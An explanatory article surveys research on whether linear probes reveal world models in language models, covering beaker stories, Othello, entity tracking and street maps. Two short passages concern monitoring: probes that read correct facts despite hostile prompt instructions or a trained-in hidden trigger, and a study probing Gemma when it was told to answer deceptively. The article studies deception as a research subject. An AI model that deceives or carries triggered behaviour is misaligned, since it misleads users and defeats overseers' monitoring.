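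When the models received coordinates as ordinary text, they were best at reproducing descriptions of places they had trained on. For the withheld areas, they did better when they received each location as a list of numbers designed to be similar for nearby points. The models had seen other texts about both cities before this training, so the withheld areas were not entirely new to them. Still, the experiment separates remembering what people write about a place from inferring what the place is like from its surroundings, two abilities that a probe score for familiar places combines.

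## Facts that change as a story goes on

A language model can recall places and dates from its training, but it has to work out the contents of a beaker in a newly invented story.

Fixed word associations cannot do this alone, because the result depends on the order of events. Suppose the first beaker holds two units of green liquid and the second holds one unit of red. Compare two sets of instructions:

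- Pour the first beaker into the second beaker. Drain the second beaker.
- Drain the second beaker. Pour the first beaker into the second beaker.

The second beaker ends up empty in one version and with two units of green in the other. Both versions contain exactly the same words, so their static word vectors have the same average, and no probe given only that average can tell them apart.

Associating *drain* with *empty* can still improve a guess, and so can assuming that a beaker hasn't changed, since most beakers in a long list stay as they were. A probe's score on changing facts therefore has to beat the score from such guesses.

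### Beakers and text adventures

In 2021 Li, Nye and Andreas tested two language models that are small by today's standards, BART (139 million parameters) and T5 (220 million). Both have an encoder, which reads a text, and a decoder, which writes a continuation. In the encoder, unlike in models such as Llama, each token can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. The encoder's activations for a beaker's opening description can therefore reflect instructions that come after it.

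The beaker texts, a collection called Alchemy, are sequences of human-written instructions, with 3,657 sequences for training and 245 for testing. The researchers began each sequence with a description of seven beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has..."). They trained BART and T5 to predict the next instruction, then froze the models and fitted the probes.

Their other texts came from TextWorld, which generates text adventure games. The player walks between rooms, opens chests and picks up keys. The researchers used 4,000 transcripts from 79 game worlds for training and 500 transcripts from nine other worlds for testing. A fact in these games can be true, false or unknown, for example because the player hasn't looked inside a chest yet.

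The probe has three parts. The first turns each possible fact into numbers by giving the same encoder a sentence such as "the second beaker has 3 red" and averaging the activations. The second decides which activations to read. For a beaker, it averages those of the eight tokens in its opening description. The third is linear, and it computes a score for each possible content c:

score(c) = e(c) · (Wh + b)

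Here h is the averaged activation for the beaker, e(c) is the averaged activation for the sentence about c, and W and b are the fitted weights. The probe picks the content with the highest score. For TextWorld, the probe averages over all mentions of an object and computes separate scores for true, false and unknown for each fact.

The table gives the percentage of beakers or whole situations for which every fact was right. In TextWorld, the single items are objects or pairs of objects rather than beakers. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for BART and the second for T5.

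| What the prediction uses | Beakers | Whole Alchemy situations | TextWorld items | Whole TextWorld situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained model | 75.0 / 75.5 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 95.2 / 96.9 | 48.7 / 53.8 |
| Model trained only on general text | 69.3 / 74.1 | 1.1 / 4.3 | 91.1 / 94.3 | 23.2 / 38.9 |
| Model trained only on the task's texts | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Untrained model | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
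| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

General training contributed more than training on the task's own texts. On single beakers, an untrained network did about as well as guessing that nothing had changed, presumably because the opening description can still be read from its activations.

### Why 75% and 14% can describe the same performance

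On Alchemy, the probe of T5 gets 75.5% of individual beakers right and 14.3% of whole situations. If errors on the seven beakers were independent, the expected share of whole situations would be 0.755⁷ = 14.0%, very close to the measured 14.3%.

The same calculation works less well for the other rows:

| | Single beakers | Whole situations, if errors were independent | Whole situations, measured |
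|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fully trained | 75.5% | 14.0% | 14.3% |
| BART, fully trained | 75.0% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
| T5, general text only | 74.1% | 12.3% | 4.3% |
| Untrained model | 64.9% | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

The guess that nothing changed, shown in the bottom row, makes at least one mistake per story because nearly every instruction changes at least one beaker. BART's errors must be spread across the stories in a similar way, which is why T5 gets nearly twice as many whole situations right although the two models differ by only half a percentage point on single beakers.

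The instructions left 62.7% of the beakers unchanged. Even if T5's probe got all of these right, it must also have got (75.5 − 62.7) / 37.3 = 34% of the changed beakers right to score 75.5% overall. If it made mistakes on unchanged beakers, it must have got more of the changed ones right.

Li, Nye and Andreas report that their probe of BART was right for 86.7% of unchanged beakers and 55.4% of changed ones. Its error rate rose with the number of instructions, from 11.3% of beakers after one to 33.4% after four. The 11.3% error rate is less impressive than it looks, because it amounts to an average of 0.8 wrong beakers out of seven, and guessing that nothing changed would usually get only one or two wrong after a single instruction.

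These error rates also suggest that the probe was rarely entirely right about the longer stories. The one-instruction situations averaged 0.8 errors, so at least 21% of them contained none. If stories of one, two, three and four instructions were equally common, as the average of their error rates suggests, the one-instruction stories account for more than five percentage points of the 7.6% of situations decoded entirely correctly from BART. For stories of two to four instructions, the probe would then have decoded at most about 3% of situations entirely correctly.

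When the probe on BART was wrong, it predicted that the beaker was empty 63.2% of the time and that it still had its starting contents the rest of the time. A probe that recovered only whether a beaker had been emptied would make only these two kinds of mistake, because it could never predict a new amount or colour. The paper doesn't report how many of the changed beakers ended up empty, so much of the 55.4% could come from this simpler information.

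Guessing from the opening description cannot reach 34% or 55% on changed beakers, and the untrained network scored well below the trained ones. Training therefore made some effects of the instructions linearly readable, even though no sentence in the text states them. The scores do not show that the models tracked exact amounts through a series of steps. In a separate experiment, the researchers swapped the activations of beaker descriptions between stories to test whether the models use the information the probe recovers.

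### Weaknesses of the experiment

The probe may only be matching words. The sentence "the second beaker has 2 green" may occur almost unchanged in the opening description, and the same encoder processes both. Li, Nye and Andreas reply that word matching helps only if the beaker's contents stay the same, so a baseline that guesses nothing changed already measures its effect. In TextWorld, only about half of the actions share words with any of the facts. Closing a chest makes "closed" true and "open" false, but the instruction resembles only "closed".

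Using the encoder on both sides matters more than you would expect from this reply. When the researchers replaced the encoded sentences with a table of positions, colours and amounts, which a small neural network turned into numbers, the score for BART fell from 75.0% to 45.7% of beakers, which is worse than guessing that nothing changed. They conclude that the state has a linear form only relative to how the model encodes sentences. If they had built their probe only from hand-made categories, they could have reported a failure.

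Part of the difficulty came from the way people phrase instructions. On artificial texts that followed a fixed template, the probe for BART got 88.2% of beakers and 35.9% of situations right.

A linear probe may also have missed much of what the activations contained. A BART decoder trained to write out the whole final state got 53.5% of Alchemy situations right from the same encoder, seven times as many as the linear probe. It scored 0% on an untrained encoder, so it couldn't solve the task from just any activations. But a decoder of this size can work out much of the final state itself, as Liu's rule-based decoder did for the stories about people and footballs.

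The high scores in TextWorld are harder to interpret. When the researchers probed the mentions of one object for facts about another, such as the word *key* for facts about the chest, accuracy on single items in T5 fell only from 94.6% to 93.2%. For BART, the share of whole situations recovered correctly didn't fall at all. The encoder may have spread the state of the game over many tokens. But the games also resemble one another, and always guessing the most frequent state gets 81.8% of items right. In Alchemy, reading a beaker's contents from another beaker's description hardly beat guessing the most frequent answer, so the Alchemy results are better evidence that a model keeps track of particular objects.

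The TextWorld labels depend partly on a language model too. The game engine records what is true, but not what a player could know at a given moment. To decide which facts to label "unknown", the researchers trained another copy of BART to predict all the facts from the transcripts and used its confidence. Some labels therefore reflect what a similar model can predict.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, read object states in TextWorld without fitting a probe. They took the activation at an object's last mention in Llama-2-70B-Chat, inserted it into a new prompt and asked the model to choose between two states. The model chose correctly 60 to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A linear probe fitted on 100 examples did about as well.

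### Facts that the text states

Several newer experiments use facts that don't change and test whether a model links the right things to each other. A model needs to do this to follow a story, since it cannot update a beaker's contents if it mixes up which beaker holds the green liquid.

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) uses texts such as "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Separate probes identify the names and the jobs from the activations of single tokens. To match people with jobs, the method compares the activations along a small set of directions called the "binding subspace". Along these directions, Greg's activation is similar to the one for *nurse* but not to the one for *physicist*. The output is a list of statements, such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

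These probes were fitted only on simple English templates, but they also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They stayed accurate even when hostile instructions in the prompt, a hidden trigger trained into the model, or gender stereotypes made the model's own answers inaccurate. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the activations lack the right fact.

A later study, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), found that the subspace for such connections shifts from one text to another while keeping its overall structure. Correcting for the shift improved R². A fixed linear probe could therefore score low on a new text because it is slightly misaligned with the subspace.

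Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, did a similar experiment with spatial relations. Their texts described simple scenes using 61 kinds of object, such as a cup above a table and a book to the left of the cup. Linear probes on a three-billion-parameter Llama model recovered the relations almost perfectly. This is a modest result because the prompt contains the words *above* and *left*.

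After the researchers reduced the activations to a few dimensions, the relation *left* pointed away from *right*, and the sum of *above* and *right* pointed almost the same way as "diagonally above and to the right". On a scale where 1 means the same direction, these sums scored 0.99 on average in two dimensions but only 0.40 in the full activations, so this geometry describes a small part of what the model computes. When the researchers grouped the activations for objects by similarity, 77.5% fell into a group that matched the object's position.

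Tehenan and colleagues also shifted the activation at the last token in one of these directions and asked the model where the object was. The answer changed as intended in 74.3% of cases overall, ranging from 100% for *above*, *below* and *left* to 5% for *behind*. This shift could make the word *left* more likely without changing the object's position on an internal map. The experiment did not include moving objects, so it cannot show whether the model updates positions.

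### Models that plan almost perfectly

A model that solves a task involving change is a better subject than one that struggles with it, because it must have at least some information about the changing state. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on plans for two classic puzzles. In Blocksworld, a robot arm moves blocks one at a time to build a given stack. In Logistics, planes carry packages between places. In the main version, the training plans listed the actions but not the situations between them. On new problems of the same size, the models reached the goal with only valid actions about 99% of the time.

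The researchers then stopped each plan at a random point, added a possible next action and probed the activations. They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of true cases that a probe finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. From the middle layers on, linear probes classified the added action as allowed or not almost perfectly. Results for the situation itself were uneven. A probe for whether the arm was empty scored perfectly, but probes for which block lay on which other block scored poorly. In Logistics, the lowest scores were for which package was at which place.

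Emami and colleagues call this partial recovery of a world model and suggest that differences in label balance may explain the pattern. The arm is empty about half the time, but of the 20 possible statements about which of five blocks lies on which, at most four can be true at once. The number of examples may matter just as much. The researchers fitted the probes on 80% of the 166 test plans, or about 133 examples, while each activation has several thousand numbers. A low score under these conditions is weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

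The planner also may not need to represent the whole stack at every moment. The arm can pick up a block if the arm is empty and nothing lies on the block. A model could work out both conditions from the earlier actions without ever listing which block lies on which.

The probes also recovered information that the models' output did not show. The researchers checked whether, at a random point in a plan, the model gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one. Models trained on random sequences of valid actions passed this test about 80% of the time. Models trained on the shortest plans passed it only 9% of the time in Blocksworld and 4% in Logistics, although probes identified valid actions just as well in both kinds of model. With six to ten blocks instead of three to five, the models trained on random sequences no longer reached any goals, but a linear probe could still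 identify the valid actions. The researchers did not test whether the models use this information to plan.

### Updating at each step

A model can follow a story in at least two ways. It can update its record of the situation after every sentence, or it can keep the sentences and work out the situation when it needs to.

In a transformer, the number of layers limits the first way. Computing the situation after the tenth instruction requires the situation after the ninth, and a token can only use what earlier tokens have computed in lower layers. Each step therefore requires another layer, so a model with 12 layers could follow about 12 steps this way.

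There is a faster way to compute the same result. A model can combine the first instruction with the second and the third with the fourth, all in one layer, and combine the two pairs in the next layer. Each layer doubles the number of instructions that a token covers. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, worked out what a probe should find under each method. For sequences of 100 instructions, their formulas give these shares of states that a probe should read correctly:

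| Layer | One step per layer | Doubling in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 3% | 8% |
| 5 | 5% | 32% |
| 7 | 7% | 100% |

Researchers trained models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families to give the order of three or five objects after each of 100 rearrangements. Probe accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if the number of rearrangements combined doubles with each layer. Experiments that replaced activations gave consistent results. The researchers found no evidence that the models simulated the rearrangements one at a time.

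Under the doubling method, a middle layer holds the combined effect of the latest instructions, for example that whatever was in first place is now in third. It doesn't yet hold the current order of the objects. A probe for the current order would score low at that layer even though the model has already done part of the computation needed for the right answer.

Some of the models also used a shortcut. In early layers, they computed whether the rearrangement took an even or odd number of swaps, before finding the exact order. Three objects have six possible orders, three reached by an even number of swaps and three by an odd number, so this information alone would raise a probe's accuracy from one in six to one in three. A middling score can therefore come from an intermediate result that rules out half the possibilities.

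These models were trained to give the current order after every instruction, so they had to compute it each time. Models trained on ordinary text rarely have to give such updates.

### Working out the answer when asked

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied models that had no special training in tracking entities. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes objects being put in, taken out or moved, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers fitted two kinds of linear probe to the activation at the last token. One predicted which box each object was in, and the other predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the unfinished sentence.

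In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for all the boxes were right less than 30% of the time for objects that the text mentioned, compared with about 12% by chance. The probes for the box in question were right almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model had apparently gathered information about that box and not about the others. Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar pattern.

The researchers also probed earlier in the text, at the box number in each operation, to see whether the model updated that box straight away. Accuracy in CodeLlama was 88%, but most objects are not in any given box, so a probe can score well by predicting "no". This probe found only 29% of the objects that were in the box, and only 13% of the objects it placed there belonged there. At the end of the question, the figures were 63% and 57%.

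Tang and colleagues conclude that language models do not build up a record of the world as they read, but the evidence has gaps. The probes used in the middle of the text read only the last layer, so they could have missed an update in a middle layer. The models also did poorly at the task in the form used for probing. After one operation on a box, CodeLlama named the box's exact contents 5% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 29% of the time. Two worked examples in the prompt raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy to 91%, but the probing experiments did not include any. The missing record may therefore just be part of the models' failure at the task.

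The models' errors do fit the conclusion, though. The models seem to mark a removed object as gone without linking that mark to a box. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove it from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3, but CodeLlama left it out of Box 3's contents in 84% of such cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. A model that kept an up-to-date list for each box should not make this error.

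Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, avoided the problem of weak performance. In their texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and then somebody swaps the contents of R and S. Asked what Box R contains, Gemma 2 9B always ranked the right object above the others in the text. They exchanged activations between slightly different versions of the text to see which tokens carried the information.

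Information about the sock reached the answer directly from the place where the text first mentions the sock. If Gemma had rewritten the contents of the boxes straight after the swap, that information should have come through the updated box instead. Information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence and had its strongest effect at the very end, where the model answers. Gemma therefore seems to keep the original contents and a record that R and S were swapped. When the question mentions R, it looks up what S originally contained. The pattern was the same with more boxes and with an extra, irrelevant swap.

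### A low score from a competent model

If a model follows every story in this way, a simple probe applied before anyone asks a question could recover at most the starting contents of each beaker, even if the model never gives a wrong answer.

On the Alchemy test texts, this probe would get 62.7% of beakers and 0% of whole situations right, even though the model could answer any question about the beakers. Guessing that nothing changed would give the same scores.

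In models such as Llama and Gemma, a token's activations cannot depend on later tokens, so the activations for the opening description cannot reflect the instructions that follow. The probe that Li, Nye and Andreas used on BART and T5 reads only the description's activations, so on these models it could only guess at the changes. In BART and T5, the encoder processes the description and the instructions together. The probe did better than the starting contents alone would allow, which shows that these encoders had computed some of the changes before the decoder wrote anything.

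This also makes it harder to compare probe results with behaviour. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) evaluated models by their predictions, got less favourable results than the probing studies, and concluded that the models either did not capture the state of the world or did not use it. Models that work out answers when asked could instead answer well but score poorly on probes.

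A low probe score can mean that the model lacks the information or that it has not yet combined it. To distinguish the two, a researcher can add a question about one beaker at a time to the same story and probe again after each question. If the scores rise sharply and the model answers correctly, the model had the information but had not yet combined it before the question. However, the later probe may only be detecting the word the model is about to produce. For example, at the end of "Box 1 contains the", the model is about to name an object.

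## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can read a fact perfectly from activations even if the fact has no effect on what the model writes. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first, h₁, is 1 if a beaker is full and −1 if it is empty. The second, h₂, grows with the length of the story. If the later layers compute the output from h₂ alone, a probe can read the beaker's state from h₁ without error, but changing h₁ will not change the output.

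Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe the general case, in which an activation has two halves and the later layers use only one of them. They expect this to happen in practice, because a linear probe on a long activation is powerful enough to pick out a simple fact that the model never uses. Researchers therefore need interventions to tell which facts the model uses.

### Criteria for a world model

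The definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose splits a network in two. In the beaker example, w is the real situation, with its glasses and liquids. Somebody describes it in a text, α(w). The first layers, f₁, turn the text into activations z, and the remaining layers, f₂, turn the activations into an output, such as the next instruction. A probe g reads the contents of the beakers from the activations. A person could also find the contents by looking at the beakers and ignoring everything else, such as the shape of the glass. If φ₁ stands for this simplified view, the activations contain a world model when both routes give the same result:

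g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w)

Both g and φ₁ have to be simple. In practice, g is usually linear and φ₁ is something people can understand. Without this condition, every network would contain a world model of something, because one could define φ₁ as whatever g produces.

An accurate probe is enough to satisfy this formula. The other criteria require more. In the table, h is any simple function, φ₂ is a function of the contents, and a picks out one aspect of the output:

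| Criterion | Formula | Meaning for the beakers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No h satisfies h(x) = g(f₁(x)) | A simple probe cannot read the contents from the text x itself |
| Emergent | No h satisfies h(f₂(z)) = g(z) | A simple probe cannot read the contents from the output |
| Causal | a(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)) | The contents determine one aspect of the output, such as which beakers it treats as empty |
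| Causally complete | f₂(z) = φ₂(g(z)) | The contents determine the whole output |
| Local | The causal formula holds only for some situations w | The contents matter in stories of this kind, but perhaps not in other texts |

The "learned" criterion is harder to meet than it looks. If a network receives a long series of readings of one quantity in a system that changes over time, a few successive readings are usually enough to reconstruct the system's whole state. Finding that state in the activations would then be weak evidence that the network learned it. For city coordinates, the comparison with averaged word vectors is a rough test of this criterion.

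The "emergent" criterion excludes cases where the task is to state the fact, such as when a model is about to name a beaker's contents.

A 2017 experiment illustrates the causal criterion. Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found that a single number in its activations tracked the reviewer's mood. The network wrote negative text when they fixed this number at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1. The number is not causally complete, since mood rarely determines the next character. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that anybody will find a causally complete world model in a system like ChatGPT. They suspect that local world models are the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose models.

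The definition concerns what happens inside a network, not how well it performs. A program that looks up every tic-tac-toe position in a table can predict the next board perfectly without having a world model in this sense. The definition also doesn't require a network to simulate the results of actions.

Real networks rarely satisfy such equations exactly, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept good approximations. They consider the imperfect beaker scores reasonable evidence that a model does more than memorise superficial statistics. But the model might combine a world model with miscellaneous rules of thumb, so they would take an approximate fit as evidence for a world model "that only partially explains the system's behavior".

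A probe's score measures how well the probe recovers the contents, but not how well those contents predict the model's output. If the probe recovers the contents only partly, the probe or its labels may be at fault, as when Othello discs are labeled black and white. If accurately decoded contents only partly predict the output, the model must also be using something else.

### Swapping the beakers

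Li, Nye and Andreas tested the causal criterion by mixing activations from two stories. Both stories opened with the same description of the beakers, but somebody then emptied the first beaker in one story and the second beaker in the other. The researchers replaced the first story's activations for the opening description of the second beaker with the corresponding activations from the other story, and left the rest unchanged.

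No actual text had produced this mixture. If the activations for a beaker's description record its current contents, though, the mixture should represent a situation in which both beakers are empty. The model's decoder should then avoid instructions to pour, drain or mix either of them. The table gives the percentage of generated instructions that meet this test, for BART and then T5:

| Activations given to the decoder | Fits both beakers being empty | Fits the first being empty | Fits the second being empty |
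|---|---|---|---|
| First story | 20.4 / 37.9 | 96.2 / 93.0 | 21.6 / 40.8 |
| Second story | 16.1 / 29.1 | 24.1 / 37.9 | 87.7 / 87.2 |
| Mixture | 57.7 / 75.4 | 86.7 / 86.8 | 64.8 / 84.5 |

With the mixture, 75.4% of T5's instructions fitted both emptied beakers, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unmixed stories. Even without mixing, T5's instructions fitted the one emptied beaker only 93.0% of the time in the first story and 87.2% in the second. If such errors are independent, about 81% of instructions would fit both emptied beakers, so 75.4% is close to the best result one could expect. The same calculation for BART gives 84%, far above the 57.7% that the researchers measured.

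The activations for a beaker's description therefore affect what the model writes about that beaker. But the researchers replaced the entire activations, not just the part their probe reads, so the decoder may rely on some other part. The test also covers only emptiness, so the swapped activations might have carried only a signal to leave the beaker alone. A stricter test would swap in activations for "two units of red" and check whether later instructions fit those contents.

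The stories in this experiment followed fixed templates, and the researchers had trained the models on similar text. The researchers also point out that the experiment does not show whether a model's mistakes in writing come from mistakes in its record of the situation.

### Editing an Othello board

The Othello network allows a more precise test, because the rules determine exactly which moves are legal on an edited board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues picked one square, for example one with a white disc, and adjusted the activation x in small steps until their non-linear probe reported a black disc there:

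x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's error measured against the edited board, and α is the step size. Unlike probe training, the method keeps the probe's weights fixed and changes the activation.

They then let the network finish its computation. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

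Nanda and colleagues needed only one addition per layer. They added a multiple of the direction p that their linear probe used for "mine", "yours" or "empty":

x′ = x + αp

The table gives the average number of errors per board. The figures without an edit compare the network's original moves with the edited board:

| Edit | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour in small steps, on boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
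| The same, on boards that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's owner by adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Undo a flip from the latest move by subtracting a direction | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Each illegal move on the network's list takes the place of a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.10 errors per board therefore means one wrong move in about 20 boards.

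The result for unreachable boards is especially informative because the network cannot have memorised which moves are legal in positions that never occur. Its later layers must be working them out from the edited board. Nanda and colleagues added their linear probe's directions to the activations, which also showed that the network uses those directions. The beaker swap could not show this.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues repeated their edit for each square to see which discs a predicted move depended on. In the network trained on random games, these were nearly always the discs that made the move legal. In a network trained on championship games, the predicted move also depended on many other discs, as one would expect when players choose moves to win.

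Both groups had to edit several layers. In an example from Li, Hopkins and colleagues, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back, and the change lasted only once they repeated the edit in later layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still have access to information that earlier layers wrote before the edit, or that the network may repair its own computation after a disturbance.

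### Shortcuts and rules in the Othello network

If the network always computed the board before the moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by applying their board probe and the network's output step to every layer. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal.

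Late in the game, most squares are full and any empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. But the board still matters at this stage, since edits to positions after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may use several methods at once, or it may start with a rough guess and correct it using the board.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* fitted a decision tree to each neuron, a unit that computes one number within a layer. Each tree used at most four successive yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move to predict the neuron's value. In layer 5, the trees predicted 913 of 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7. Some of these neurons respond when a diagonal pattern makes a particular move legal.

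The researchers then set the neurons for one pattern to zero and compared positions where that pattern made a move legal with positions where a different pattern did. For squares outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first group and 8% of the second. The neurons therefore contribute to the moves their rules describe, but in the first group the move still usually kept more than a tenth of its probability. The researchers conclude that there are other mechanisms they have not found.

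Rules like these are compatible with a world model, because a network needs some way to get from a board to a list of moves. The late-game shortcuts, however, may let the network predict moves without using the whole board.

### Readable facts with little effect

The evidence that ordinary language models use what a probe reads is weaker. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) fitted a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe beat a baseline. The first probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much removing the directions worsened the model's word predictions.

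*Decodability is Not Causality*, from September 2026, examined a single probe in more detail. The researchers gave Google's Gemma 2 9B factual statements and instructed it to answer deceptively, with "True" or "False". A direction in its activations separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. A sparse autoencoder then split each activation into 16,384 features, few of which are active at the same time. Each feature contributes

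fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

to the probe's reading, where fᵢ is how active the feature is, dᵢ is its direction and w is the probe's list of weights.

The researchers ranked the features once by how closely they aligned with the probe (the size of w · dᵢ) and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to each of them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance alone would give about two. The researchers then removed different parts of the activations and counted how many answers changed:

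| Removed from the activations | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The model uses the direction that the probe found, but the probe's weights are a poor guide to which features affect the model's answers. The features most aligned with the probe moved its reading about three times as much as the shared features did, but changed about half as many answers. One reason is that alignment ignores how active a feature is (fᵢ), so a closely aligned feature may rarely be active. A set of 16 features chosen by their whole contribution, including how active they were, changed 17.6% of the answers. A larger set of 54 shared features changed 27%.

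Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. The share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. These features seem to push the model towards saying "True" rather than control whether it tells the truth. The experiment covers one layer of one model, so it does not show how common the mismatch is.

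### Moving a city to another country

A similar gap appears for facts about places. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied facts about which larger group something belongs to, such as that Tokyo is in Japan and Japan is in Eastern Asia. They derived a direction for each group from the model's own computation, using only items that the model could already classify correctly. They fitted the method on some branches of each hierarchy and tested it on others. For places, they fitted it on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested it on Asia and Africa.

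To see whether a model used these directions, they edited activations in every layer. For Paris, they would subtract the direction for "part of France" and add the one for "part of Germany". The edit succeeded if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. The table compares the share of groups that they could read correctly with the share of edits that worked:

| Items | Llama 3.2 3B, read | Llama 3.2 3B, edited | Qwen3 14B, read | Qwen3 14B, edited |
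|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Research topics | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

Probes could read organism groups almost as easily from Qwen3 14B as from the smaller Llama model, but edits worked less than a fifth as often in Qwen3 14B. The researchers had chosen the settings for each model on separate examples, so a badly chosen edit strength probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Qwen3 14B may use other directions, or it may use the same information in a way that a linear edit cannot control.

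Directions derived from one kind of item often worked for reading another kind, but rarely for editing it. This suggests that different kinds of item share some of the information that lets a probe read a group, while the information that affects the model's answers is more specific to each kind.

The edits to places also affected answers about larger regions. Sakata and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B to place the Israeli city of Tiberias in Morocco, changing only the city's country. The model then also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. When an edit should have changed the country, region and continent, it succeeded for the country 30% of the time, the region 56% and the continent 63%. When only the country should have changed, the region and the continent each stayed the same 85% of the time.

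Country information therefore influences more than the country's name. But these edits changed group labels, and they could work just as well in a model that had learned which continent each country belongs to but had not learned any coordinates.

### Correct values behind wrong answers

A model can also give a wrong answer while its activations contain the right one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this with prompts that assign one word to a first key and another to a second, with long stretches of filler after each. The prompt then asks for the first key's word. A random guess among the roughly 50 possible words would be right about 2% of the time.

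With 256 tokens of filler after each key, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B answered 20% of the prompts correctly. In the trials where it chose a wrong word from the list, a linear probe fitted to its final activation found the correct word 73.9% of the time. With 512 tokens of filler, the model got every answer wrong and the probe's accuracy fell to 39.0%. In a harder version, one key received three words in turn and the model had to give the first. The probe's accuracy was then 35.4% with 256 tokens of filler and 12.4% with 512.

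Because the model wrote a different word in all these trials, the probe was not simply detecting the word the model was about to write. But the correct word may still have influenced the model's scores for the next word, which are themselves weighted sums of the final activation, apart from a rescaling. The correct word may often have scored second, just behind the more recent one, and a probe that learned to discount the recent word would then find it.

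With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400. The researchers also copied activations from successful runs into failed ones. The attention steps of late layers tended to restore the right word, while the steps in those layers that transform each activation separately tended to damage it. Late processing can therefore prevent information from reaching the answer even though a probe can still read it.

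### A street map that does not fit together

Conversely, a model can have states that a probe can read and predict almost perfectly, but still behave as if its picture of the world were inconsistent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences of turns through New York City streets. The models gave valid directions for journeys they had not trained on, and probes could read the current location well.

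The researchers then tested whether the models treated locations consistently. Two routes that end at the same corner should allow the same continuations, while two that end at different corners should differ in at least one. Checking only the next turn can miss a failure. After two routes to the same corner, a model might allow the same next turn but, two turns later, allow a street after only one of the routes.

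This happened even in the model trained on random walks through the city. For routes that ended at the same place, that model scored 100% when the test covered only the next turn, but 50% when it included longer continuations.

The researchers also drew the street map that the models' directions implied. MIT News reports in *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world* that the map contained many streets that don't exist, some connecting distant intersections. The models' performance dropped sharply when the researchers closed streets and added detours.

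The Othello network trained on random games did better on the same tests. Unlike the championship network, it kept playing almost perfectly after the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones, which is consistent with the successful edits to its board. Vafa suggests in the same MIT article that random games show a network more of the possible moves, including bad ones that champions avoid.

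The taxi models' probe scores are compatible with their faulty map. A probe's score measures how often it finds the right location on typical routes, while a map has to be consistent across all routes, including unusual ones. Later layers may also use familiar sequences of turns instead of the location in some situations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would describe the resulting world model as local or incomplete. Vafa and colleagues judge a model only by its behaviour, so a perfect lookup table would pass by their standard.

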